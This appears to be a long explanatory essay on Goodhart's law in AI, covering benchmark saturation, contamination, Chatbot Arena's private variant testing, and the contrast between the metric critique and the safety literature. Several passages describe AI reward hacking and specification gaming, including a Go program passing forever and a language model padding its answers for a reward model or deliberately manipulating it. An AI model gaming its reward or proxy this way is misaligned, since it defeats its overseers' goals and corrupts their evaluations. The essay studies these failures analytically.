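People who can see several numbers at least know what they are giving up, so I don't think the objection rules out the remedy. But the objection makes the other two remedies more important, because somebody has to choose the metrics and the weights.

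Chris Wiggins, the chief data scientist of The New York Times, argued that companies should do qualitative research because they can't foresee everything their users will experience, and so can't know in advance what to measure. Jonah Peretti's email to Facebook, for example, described angry comment threads that the ranking formula was counting as successes. On involving the people affected, Thomas thought most teachers could have predicted what would happen when schools judged them mainly by test scores.

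Thomas and Uminsky's 2022 article added external audits of algorithms as a fourth remedy. But auditors need metrics too, and *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* warns that Goodhart's law is also a problem for them. Thomas and Uminsky call their framework evidence-based, but most of the evidence in the preprint concerns the failures of metrics. The preprint doesn't report, for instance, whether Clifford Chance's lawyers behaved differently under the seven criteria.

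### What leaderboards leave out

Language researchers had a more specific complaint, that benchmarks quickly became too easy for models. GLUE, a 2018 benchmark, combined nine English-language tasks into one score. Its creators thought existing methods could not solve it, but models reached its ceiling within a year, according to *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). Models soon overtook humans at the top of the leaderboard for SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor.

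Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, asked how well leaderboards reflect what people want from a model. A user benefits from any gain in accuracy but is worse off if the model is larger, slower or uses more energy. On a leaderboard, only rank counts. Suppose the best simple model scores 81 per cent on a task and a very large one scores 92. Many users might prefer a small, fast model that scores 85, but it would not rank first, so researchers have less reason to build it.

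Researchers do build smaller, faster models. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, is 40 per cent smaller and 60 per cent faster, and keeps 97 per cent of BERT's performance. But Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that leaderboards did nothing to encourage this work. They proposed that leaderboards require figures for size, speed and energy use, and let each user choose how much each measure counts and see a personal ranking. This is a good way for individual users to weigh the measures, but it doesn't help a conference reviewer or a journalist who wants to know which model is best.

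In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 papers from leading language and computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2021 to check what researchers report. Of the 195 papers that evaluated a model, 175 used test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used any other kind. Just 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, 26 gave error bars, and none analysed fairness.

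Hutchinson and colleagues accept that accuracy on a standard test set can be a sensible way to compare learning algorithms. It is a much weaker basis for deciding whether to use a model, because that requires six assumptions:

1. Only the model's consequences matter, and not, for example, whether people consented to the use of their data.
2. The inputs and the correct answers capture everything important about the setting.
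3. The inputs no longer matter once the model has made its prediction.
4. Benefits and harms can be expressed as numbers and averaged across people.
5. All errors are equally bad.
6. The test data resemble the cases the model will meet in use.

A vision system that misses a pedestrian on the pavement gets the same score as one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road. Most of these gaps, like the problem with the billing codes, would exist even if nobody tried to maximize accuracy.

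In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of Goodhart's law. They had online workers rate the output of ten systems from a leaderboard for programs that answer questions and pick out the sentences supporting each answer. The automatic scores correlated poorly with the human ratings and became less informative the more the field used them. The sample is small, and Schuff and colleagues describe their evidence as initial.

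### Repair general benchmarks or abandon them

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, made a more basic objection, which concerned construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary (one is for carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues think that people make a similar claim for benchmarks of general ability.

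GLUE's creators chose its tasks from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues. They discarded many for practical reasons such as licensing problems and complicated formats. The remaining tasks were ones that some researchers found interesting, but they weren't based on a systematic account of the skills that understanding a language requires. ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for a different purpose. About 45 per cent of its images came from the United States, and only about 1 per cent each from China and India. Yet in January 2021 Microsoft called its model outperforming humans on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI".

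New test sets like those of Recht and colleagues can't answer this objection, because they reproduce the original's choices.

Raji and colleagues concluded that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability. They recommended keeping benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities in other ways, such as running systematic test suites, analyzing a model's errors, reporting results separately for different groups of people, and removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

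Earlier that year, Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, had agreed that language benchmarks were broken but argued for repairing them. They set out four criteria:

- A better score should be strong evidence that a model is better at the task.
- The correct answers should be reliable and unambiguous.
- The test should be large or hard enough to detect differences that matter.
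- The benchmark should expose harmful social biases and not reward them.

The second criterion is harder to meet than it sounds, because people disagree about some of the answers. Most Americans would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not imply "Ed ate a sandwich", but some would disagree. One study found that about 20 per cent of the examples in several datasets of this kind were significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training data which answer people usually give, while each human in the comparison gives their own opinion. The model may then get a "superhuman" score without understanding language better than people do.

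The third criterion gets more demanding as models improve. Going from 98 to 98.1 per cent accuracy removes the same share of the remaining errors as going from 80 to 81, but Bowman and Dahl estimate that detecting it takes about a hundred times as many test cases. The number needed is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{d}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy and $d$ is the share of cases that exactly one of the two models gets right. Making $\delta$ ten times smaller does multiply the number by a hundred if $d$ stays the same. But models with 98 per cent accuracy make far fewer errors, so $d$ will probably shrink too, and the real factor may be closer to ten. Even so, large tests are expensive. Bowman and Dahl calculated that 500,000 examples, each labelled by ten people, would cost more than $1 million.

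The two positions are closer than they look, because both sides want benchmarks with a clearly stated task. Bowman also commented on a draft of Raji and colleagues' paper, and Bender, one of its authors, gave feedback on Bowman and Dahl's. The two sides differ over whether a well-chosen sample of tasks could ever stand for general language understanding. Bowman and Dahl admit that nobody can prove a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to, but they see no choice except to strengthen the connection between the two, because researchers can only test models on concrete data. Raji and colleagues think calling a benchmark "general" is itself harmful, since it encourages a whole field to aim at one dataset.

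Raji and colleagues seem clearly right about what a company can claim from a high score. But their alternatives don't provide a common measure, and Bowman and Dahl warn that without a trusted one, specialists can choose tests that hide their lack of progress.

### Model cards and datasheets

One response was to publish more information alongside the score. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, and in 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards. A model card is a short document that describes a model's intended uses, limitations, ethical issues and performance in different conditions. A datasheet is a similar document for a dataset. Both fit Thomas and Uminsky's advice to combine numbers with qualitative accounts.

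Large AI developers now commonly publish a model card, or a longer "system card", with a new model, but the reporting habits behind model cards spread more slowly among researchers. Hutchinson and colleagues rarely found separate results for different groups, although part of their sample predates model cards. Bowman and Dahl found that most papers reporting SuperGLUE results left out the gender bias score, even though SuperGLUE required entrants to run the bias test before they could see their other results. Neither finding shows whether good documentation changes how people use a model.

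### Benchmarks that change

Another response was to keep replacing the test. Dynabench, a web platform that Kiela and colleagues launched with support from Facebook, collects new examples in rounds:

1. The organizers put one or more of the best current models on the platform.
2. People write examples that they think the model will get wrong, and see its answer immediately.
3. Other people check the examples that fooled the model, to make sure that the mistake was really the model's.
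4. Researchers use the new examples to test models and to train stronger ones, which become the targets of the next round.

The platform started with four tasks. The error rate below is the share of all examples that both fooled the model and passed the human check.

| Task | Rounds | Examples | Confirmed error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 170,294 | 33.2 |
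| Answering questions about a text | 2 | 36,406 | 33.7 |
| Recognizing positive or negative opinions | 3 | 19,975 | 35.0 |
| Detecting hate speech | 4 | 41,255 | 43.9 |

On the first task, models that scored over 90 per cent on older benchmarks scored no more than 50 per cent on the second and third rounds, where random guessing among three answers would score about 33. The hate speech results also suggested that the method could improve models. After four rounds of retraining, the final model scored 94 per cent on a separate set of diagnostic tests, better than the models the tests' creators had tried.

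Examples of this kind cost about $1 each, compared with 50 to 64 cents for two older datasets, and the cost rises as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues hoped that dynamic benchmarks would last long enough to justify the expense.

Bowman and Dahl objected that a benchmark built from the questions a target model gets wrong can favour models that make different errors rather than fewer. Suppose the target gets 1,000 out of 10,000 questions wrong and those 1,000 become the benchmark, so that it now scores zero. A new model that also gets 1,000 of the original questions wrong, but makes errors unrelated to the target's, will fail only about 100 of the benchmark questions and score 90 per cent. Kiela and colleagues suggested using several different models as targets and keeping the old tests alongside the new ones, which should reduce the problem.

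Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied how much repeated rounds of data collection and model building can improve models. They assumed that researchers can always build a model with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ on the current data, that annotators find all of its mistakes, and that each new dataset mixes those mistakes with the earlier data in equal parts. Under these assumptions, a majority vote of three models built this way has an error rate of the order of $\varepsilon^2$.

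If $\varepsilon$ is 2 per cent, the first model is wrong on at most 2 per cent of cases. Those cases make up half of the second dataset, so the second model is wrong on at most 4 per cent of them, and both models are wrong on at most 0.08 per cent of all cases. The same reasoning gives at most 0.12 per cent for the first and third models and 0.24 per cent for the second and third. The vote is wrong only when at least two models are, so its error rate is at most 0.44 per cent.

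After three rounds the guarantee stops improving, because each earlier batch of mistakes becomes a smaller part of the data and later models can lose what earlier ones had learned. Wrong labels are a further problem, since a perfect model would "fail" only on the mislabelled cases, and the next batch would then contain only those cases. Shirali and colleagues showed that a more elaborate design, which runs several dynamic benchmarks and combines their results, can reduce the error to the order of $\varepsilon^3$, but this design would be much harder to organize.

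Their simulations on two popular datasets suggested that progress can stall in practice too, and they cite experiments in which adversarial examples did not necessarily make models more accurate or robust. According to *Dynatask* (2022), a Stanford team used the platform to build a new dataset of opinions, and Facebook and the University of Maryland began collecting quiz questions. The organizers of another task used only the platform's leaderboard and evaluation tools and had not yet collected data on it.

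## How the metric critique differed from the safety literature

Two large studies suggest that researchers in AI ethics and AI safety mostly worked separately. But neither study counted citations of Goodhart's law, and some people who wrote about the law had read the other field's work. Both groups agreed that proxies fail when they become targets, but they differed over who exploits the failure, whose goals a proxy should serve and how to respond.

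### How separate the two fields were

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms. They then had a language model discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its matching terms came from one list, and only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed.

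They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out authors with a single paper. In 83.1 per cent of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same field. If the same people had chosen partners at random, the figure would have been about 51 per cent.

But 51 per cent of the authors in this network were mixed. If there are only two groups, the separate figures for safety (73.5 per cent) and ethics (68.2 per cent) give exactly 83.1 per cent, so the calculation probably left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice makes the gap look clearer than it was.

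The abstract also reports that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields, but the results give this figure for authors. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors that join the two fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so the whole network depends on a few prolific people, whichever field they work in.

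Their evidence on distance is also mixed. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs. That is less than the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels were assigned at random, but more than the 15 per cent for pairs of ethics researchers.

The study can't show whether the two uses of Goodhart's law were separate, because it treats "Goodhart's law" as a safety term. An ethics paper that mentioned the law by name would have counted as mixed. The study also leaves out blog posts, preprints and everything before 2020, so it misses Garrabrant's original taxonomy.

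Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of 3,555 papers. The sample included all papers from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018 and a similar number of safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how directly it discussed the other field's positions and, separately, on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Of these papers, 95.4 per cent scored below 3 on both, which the study classified as "disengagement".

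Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but low marks can't establish that, since someone measuring the accuracy of face recognition has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI. A plainer result is that 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never mention the other field. The marks are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers by hand, agreement was modest, and it improved only after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own marks.

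The same study found that researchers in both fields worry about inflated benchmarks, leaked test answers and unsuitable metrics. Among the 163 papers outside the disengaged group, the most common theme was whether evaluations justify the claims based on them. This theme appeared in about three quarters of the papers from each field.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, found something similar when they surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers tended to value research on human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Yet many technical participants criticized reducing complicated matters to one number to optimize. "People have this obsession with a single metric," one interviewee complained. Most participants came through a conference that brings the two fields together, so they are probably more open to each other's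 methods than their colleagues are.

### The cross-citations of 2020

When Thomas turned the 2019 blog post into a paper with Uminsky, they added a review of earlier research. It summarized Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law and discussed a public list, kept by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, of dozens of examples of reward hacking, or "specification gaming". In one example, a program modelled on the Go champion AlphaGo learned to pass forever when passing was allowed.

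Thomas and Uminsky regarded such cases as a subset of their own subject. They wrote that reward hacking usually refers to an algorithm's internal behaviour, whereas they were mainly interested in systems that mix human and algorithmic behaviour. The distinction is fair, since the Go program acted without human help and the fraud at Wells Fargo did not require AI.

They also cited quantilizers, a method for limiting how hard a system optimizes, which Jessica Taylor of MIRI had proposed in 2016 and presented at a workshop on AI, ethics and society. The two communities therefore had at least some venues in common.

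They also cite a 2018 survey of AI ethics in which Green worried about "Goodharting" explanations, meaning that an algorithm might learn to give answers people find appealing instead of accurate ones. Although Green was writing about ethics, the optimizer in this example is the algorithm, as in most safety work.

Citations also went the other way, as in Manheim's 2023 article. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* applied AI research on Goodhart's law to competition between people, treating competitive pressure as equivalent to optimization pressure.

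The authors on each side knew of the other's work, as these citations show, but the citations had little effect on what either side recommended. Thomas and Uminsky took their remedies from management research and applied ethics, and did not use quantilizers.

### Point by point

| | Metric critique | Safety literature |
|---|---|---|
| Who optimizes | People, firms and research fields, often with software | The AI system itself |
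| What the proxy stands for | A social good such as learning, health or well-being | What the designers, or people in general, want the system to do |
| Typical examples | Hospital waiting times, clickbait, fraudulent bank accounts | A Go program that passes forever, a trading system that crashes the market |
| When harm occurs | Already, even with weak software | Increasingly, as optimization gets stronger |
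| Whose values count | Those of the people affected, who may disagree with the organization | Usually those of whoever sets the goal |
| Main remedies | Several measures, participation, regulation | Limited optimization, uncertainty about the objective |

The table describes tendencies, and every row has exceptions. On who optimizes, *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, a legal article about recommender systems, attributes Goodhart's law entirely to human reactions. People change their behaviour when someone starts using a measure, whether they set the target or have to meet it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a safety paper about AI systems that are part of the world they reason about, attributes the law to optimization itself, with no need for anyone to react to the measure. A system's typical outputs may be fine, but "optimizing too hard" takes it into cases where the proxy no longer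 works.

Thomas and Uminsky say that Goodhart's law gets worse as a metric gains power over people's lives. The English hospitals, for example, gamed their waiting times under a regime that researchers described as "targets with an element of terror". In the safety literature, Manheim and Garrabrant say that it gets worse as the search for high scores becomes more powerful. A crude essay-grading program has a lot of power over people's lives but almost no power to search for high scores.

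A made-up example shows why the power of the search might matter. Suppose a program picks the highest scorer from a pool of candidates whose true quality follows a bell curve. The scores are exact, except that a bug adds 10 standard deviations to the score of one candidate in a thousand. With a pool of 10, the winner's true quality is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. This rises to 2.3 with 100 candidates but falls to 1.4 with 1,000, because a pool that large probably contains a candidate with an inflated score, who then wins.

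A wider search therefore improves the outcome at first and then worsens it. In this example, the harm is only a missed opportunity, because candidates with the bug are average. If the bug favoured harmful options, a wider search would be dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* warns that the usual tests may not reveal such a problem before a system is in use. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes effects of different strength without assuming that a proxy's errors are independent of the goal. Harm therefore grows with optimization power for some proxies but not others.

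The two literatures differ most deeply over whose values count. In their mathematics, Manheim and Garrabrant define the goal as whatever the regulator wants. Suppose a video platform wants advertising revenue, and watch time tracks revenue perfectly. The platform then has no Goodhart problem, even if its users are miserable. A critic who thinks the platform should serve its users would say it has the wrong goal, and none of their four variants of Goodhart's law covers that complaint.

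Safety researchers recognize that goals are hard to state. *Embedded Agency* lists "We don't know what we want" among the main problems of giving an AI system values. Manheim adds that people may want incompatible things. Education, for example, is supposed to prepare pupils for jobs, satisfy their curiosity and produce informed citizens, and a single metric may not track all three. But safety researchers mostly treat the difficulty of stating goals as a gap in knowledge, whereas AI ethics researchers treat it as a question of who gets to decide. Among the papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied, methods for involving the people affected were almost entirely absent from those on safety.

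### Two examples and the four variants

American schools that judged teachers by test scores are one of Thomas and Uminsky's main examples. A comparable example from the safety side is a language model that learns from a reward model, meaning a second model trained to predict which answers people will approve of. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal variant. Both examples can be extended to all four:

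| Variant | Teachers judged by test scores | Language model judged by a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top teacher was partly lucky with that year's class | The top answer partly benefits from random errors in the reward model |
| Extremal | Pupils do almost nothing except practise for the test, so a very high score no longer indicates broad learning | Answers become far longer than any that people rated |
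| Causal | A school teaches exam technique, which raises scores more than knowledge | Informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model favours length, and the language model adds words without information |
| Adversarial | Teachers change their pupils' scores | The language model deliberately manipulates the reward model |

The first three rows are similar, and the main disagreement is in the last. Teachers and principals in at least six states altered scores. By contrast, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* said adversarial effects were unlikely in its own experiments because the models were too weak to carry out such strategies. It warned that the patterns it had measured might no longer hold once models were capable enough.

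Manheim and Garrabrant note that a teacher who changes grades is a case of causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but a different case if the teacher is an agent whom someone else regulates. An AI system can likewise be classified in two ways. If it is only a tool, its exploits are side effects of its designers' optimization. If its goals differ from theirs, it is like the teacher who cheats a regulator. Much of the safety literature is about how a tool might become such an agent, whereas the metric critique deals with employees, publishers and borrowers, who are already agents.

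The school example also includes a harm that the four variants leave out. Suppose pupils who know enough to score 50 arrive with altered scores of 65, and an honest teacher raises their real level to 58. Their recorded scores fall by 7 points even though they gained 8, and the teacher may lose their job. Thomas and Uminsky mention a teacher whom evaluators called "creative and motivating" and whom the school system dismissed on the basis of its algorithm. The taxonomy describes how a proxy stops tracking the regulator's goal, so it doesn't cover harm to people who didn't game the proxy.

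### Restraining the optimizer or the institution

MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper used the example of an AI system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. A system that maximizes profit has no reason to avoid a plan that happens to crash the market. A quantilizer works differently:

1. The designers specify a base distribution, which is a range of plans with a probability for each, for instance the plans that careful human traders would use.
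2. The system ranks these plans by the proxy, here the expected profit.
3. It keeps only the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, such as the top 1 per cent.
4. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

Discarding the other plans makes each remaining plan at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any kind of harm $c$ that is never negative, this gives

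$$E_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\text{base}}[c]$$

Suppose one in 10,000 of the human traders' plans would crash the market, and these plans have the highest expected profit. A maximizer would choose one every time, while a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent would choose one at most 1 per cent of the time. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which plans are dangerous.

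Thomas and Uminsky pointed out that the system usually passes over the best plan even when it is harmless, and that the method depends on how well anyone understands what a safe base distribution looks like. The guarantee also weakens with repetition, so after 100 independent choices with a 1 per cent risk each, the chance of at least one crash is 63 per cent. Ryan Carey, in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (2019), found that quantilizing gives the best guarantee if the human examples are good enough and the proxy overestimates performance. If the proxy underestimates performance, plain imitation or plain optimization is better.

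Another safety remedy is to leave the system uncertain about its objective. Suppose a household robot finds some old papers. By its estimate, there is a 90 per cent chance that its owner wants them thrown away, which would be worth 10 points to the owner, and a 10 per cent chance that they are irreplaceable, in which case the owner would lose 200. A robot that acted only on the more likely guess would throw the papers away, which is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11$ points on average. Asking first loses 1 point but avoids throwing away irreplaceable papers, so it is worth $0.9 \times 10 - 1 = 8$ points on average.

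This only works if someone can settle the matter when asked. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley considered the harder case of several goals that don't reduce to one another. Eckersley used impossibility theorems from ethics to argue against giving powerful AI systems a single utility function, a formula that assigns every outcome a value. This is close to Thomas and Uminsky's advice not to combine several metrics into one score, but it comes from a different body of theory.

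The metric critique's remedies are aimed at organizations. Thomas and Uminsky considered using several measures, consulting the people affected, and having outsiders set rules. They cited Tom Slee's argument that algorithms remain accurate only if rules limit how people can game them, and that companies have reasons to write those rules in their own interest. Slee suggested that journalists might be better placed than Facebook to set the rules for its News Feed, because they don't share the company's financial incentives.

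Some remedies work in only one of the two settings. Manheim suggests that institutions might keep their metrics secret or choose them only afterwards, so that people can't aim at them, though he accepts that this may be unfair to those being judged. But designers can't hide an objective function from the training procedure that optimizes it. A quantilizer would not have helped Wells Fargo, because the trouble there came from managers who kept demanding higher numbers.

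### Distraction and vagueness

The most common complaint against the safety literature is that it distracts people from present harm. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, critics argue that talent, money and attention are limited, so whatever goes to speculative disasters can't help the people AI is already hurting, many of them from marginalized groups. A 2023 *Nature* editorial took a similar position, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes it as urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

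*Big bang, low bar* replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This argument justifies some attention to catastrophic risk, but doesn't settle how much attention to take away from other work.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones, and reading about catastrophic risks did not lessen their concern about present harms. This is good evidence about how the public reacts to news, but the complaint is mainly about what researchers, funders and governments choose to work on, which the experiments did not measure.

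A related criticism is that safety researchers drew up their list of problems without looking at enough real failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024; listed as a 2020 workshop paper in the references of *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022), Raji and Dobbe compared the 2016 agenda with actual incidents. They concluded that the safety vocabulary describes a range of real problems, but that explaining why systems and their safeguards fail also requires studying the people and organizations around them. This criticism is easier to accept than the argument about distraction, because safety researchers can respond to it by gathering better evidence, without changing what they study.

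Some ethics researchers go further and argue that people who fear losing control of AI assume it has abilities that deployed systems often lack. This argument has become less convincing as AI agents have improved.

The usual complaint about social critique, in turn, is that it yields no technical method. Roytburg and Miller write that calls for justice or inclusivity may be too unspecific to guide the design or training of a model. This is partly true of Thomas and Uminsky's framework, which does not specify how to weight the metrics.

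The metric critique included work as mathematical as anything in the safety literature, such as Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm, Perdomo and colleagues' condition for stable retraining, and Milli and colleagues' method for ranking Twitter notifications.

Another reply rejects the demand itself. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from earlier technological disasters, objects to a "solutionist framing" in which every problem with technology needs more or better technology. It argues that safety depends on continual effort by a whole organization, and recommends senior safety staff, incentives for habitual critics, serious reviews after near misses, and processes that others can trace. A company could follow all of these recommendations, but none would help it choose an objective function.

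## Language model leaderboards and the science of measurement, 2023 to 2026

When Recht and colleagues rebuilt two image benchmarks in 2019, every model's score fell but the ranking hardly changed. Those models had all trained on the same published images. Language models train on text from much of the web, and their developers rarely reveal exactly which text. Language models can also write essays and repair programs, so a fixed set of questions covers much less of what people use them for. Researchers responded with hundreds of new benchmarks, and with leaderboards that rank models by users' votes.

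### When the test is in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data contain test questions or answers. It can happen without intent and, unlike adaptive overfitting, without repeated submissions. For example, people may copy a published benchmark's questions into forums and code repositories, where a program that gathers training text picks them up.

Suppose model A correctly answers 62 per cent of questions that were not in its training data, and model B answers 60 per cent. B's training data included a tenth of the test, and B gets 95 per cent of those questions right. Its score is $0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 95 = 63.5$, so it ranks above A. A little contamination can reverse a ranking, which years of competition on ImageNet mostly did not do.

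Riddell, Ni and Cohan tested in 2024 whether models do better on programming exercises that resemble their training data (recounted in Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). In two popular sets of exercises, they found a gap of 32 to 62.5 per cent between models' performance on the exercises most similar to their training data and on the least similar ones. Some of that gap may exist because exercises that appear often on the web are probably also easier. A cleaner approach is to test models only on questions newer than their training data. LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark presented at a conference in 2025, records the date of each problem so that testers can do this.

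### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, which began as an academic project in 2023, largely avoids leaked questions by letting its visitors write new ones:

1. A visitor types a question or an instruction.
2. Two anonymous models answer it.
3. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie.
4. The site combines the votes from all such "battles" into a rating for each model, and ranks the models by rating.

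Counting wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each competitor a number for its strength. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of models A and B, the chance that A wins a battle is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

and the site looks for the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64 per cent of the time.

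The site can compare two models that have never been matched against each other. If A beats B in two battles out of three, the odds are 2 to 1, or a lead of 120 points. If B beats C in three battles out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, or a lead of 191 points. The formula then puts A 311 points ahead of C and predicts that A would beat C in six battles out of seven.

This only works if a model's strength carries over from one opponent to the next and a chain of battles links every model to every other. The recorded battles must also be a fair sample of how each model performs.

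### Private tests before a public score

That last assumption did not hold for some of the best-known companies. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. It opens with Goodhart's original sentence and cites Thomas and Uminsky, so it builds directly on the earlier critique of metrics. Many of its authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

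"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Chatbot Arena let certain companies test many versions of a model in private, look at the ratings, and publish only the version they preferred. The paper draws on a sample of battles, collected between January and March 2025, that recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in March alone, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten, and no academic laboratory had any.

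Chatbot Arena's operators allowed developers to keep the best of many submissions. Baidu's team had done the same in 2015, but had to open extra accounts to get around a submission limit.

### What picking the best variant is worth

Every rating contains some luck, because it depends on a limited number of votes. A company that tests several equally good variants and publishes the highest rating will therefore tend to publish a lucky one. If the variants all have a true rating of $\mu$ and their measured ratings vary around it with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the best of $N$ will on average score

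$$\mu + m_N\,\sigma$$

where $m_N$ is the average of the largest of $N$ random draws from a standard bell curve. For 2 draws it is 0.56, for 10 it is 1.54, and for 27 it is 2.0.

Singh and colleagues supply a realistic value for $\sigma$. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, and each copy's rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. The middle column below uses that figure. The right-hand column also assumes that the variants' true ratings differ, with a standard deviation of 25 points, because voters prefer some variants to others.

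| Variants tested | Average published score, all variants equal | Average published score, variants differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 | 1215 |
| 5 | 1213 | 1232 |
| 10 | 1217 | 1242 |
| 27 | 1222 | 1255 |

Luck alone would therefore have added only about 22 points to the best of 27 equally good variants, but that is still enough to pass several competitors. The two identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model, both of which they had judged good enough to release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

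Their simulations suggest larger gains, but the paper gives two inconsistent figures. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. The second figure is close to the 51 points that the right-hand column implies for 20 variants. The first would require the variants' scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, which seems high for versions of one model.

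If the variants really differ, the regressional formula implies that about 84 per cent of the winner's lead in the right-hand column reflects a real preference among voters, which further votes would not erase. The company has found the version that visitors to Chatbot Arena like best. But nearly finished models are usually better at different tasks, and a developer who chooses between them by Arena rating favours whatever those visitors reward. A rival that submitted only one model also looks worse, even if its models are better on average.

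### Unequal access to votes and questions

Each battle gives a developer a free sample of the questions people ask. A company that runs its own model receives every question visitors send to it, but a developer whose model someone else hosts could request only 20 per cent of the data from its own battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 per cent of all Arena data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent.

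Part of the difference arose because the site showed some models more often than others. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34 per cent of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3 per cent. The site had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing so many models weakens the chains of battles that the ratings depend on.

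Singh and colleagues trained several copies of a model on equal amounts of data, with 0, 30 or 70 per cent of it from Arena. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, an automatic test whose results closely track Arena rankings. The share of wins rose from 23.5 per cent without Arena data to 49.9 per cent with the most, but the Arena data helped little on other tasks. This is good evidence that a company could raise its Arena rating by training on such data without improving its model much in general, though it doesn't show that any company did so.

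### Llama 4 and the operators' reply

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised the Chatbot Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. Their own rules did not require the model on the leaderboard to match the one released to the public, which made the confusion possible.

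When Singh and colleagues published their findings later that month, the operators answered that they invited every provider to submit more models, and that it isn't unfair to one company if another tests more often. This is a reasonable defence of private testing, which Singh and colleagues accept has legitimate uses before a model's release, but a weaker defence of how the site ran it. Cohere learned that other companies were testing several variants at once only after it complained to the operators in November 2024 that its own model was getting too few battles. An open invitation also doesn't make the highest of 27 ratings a fair estimate of a model's strength.

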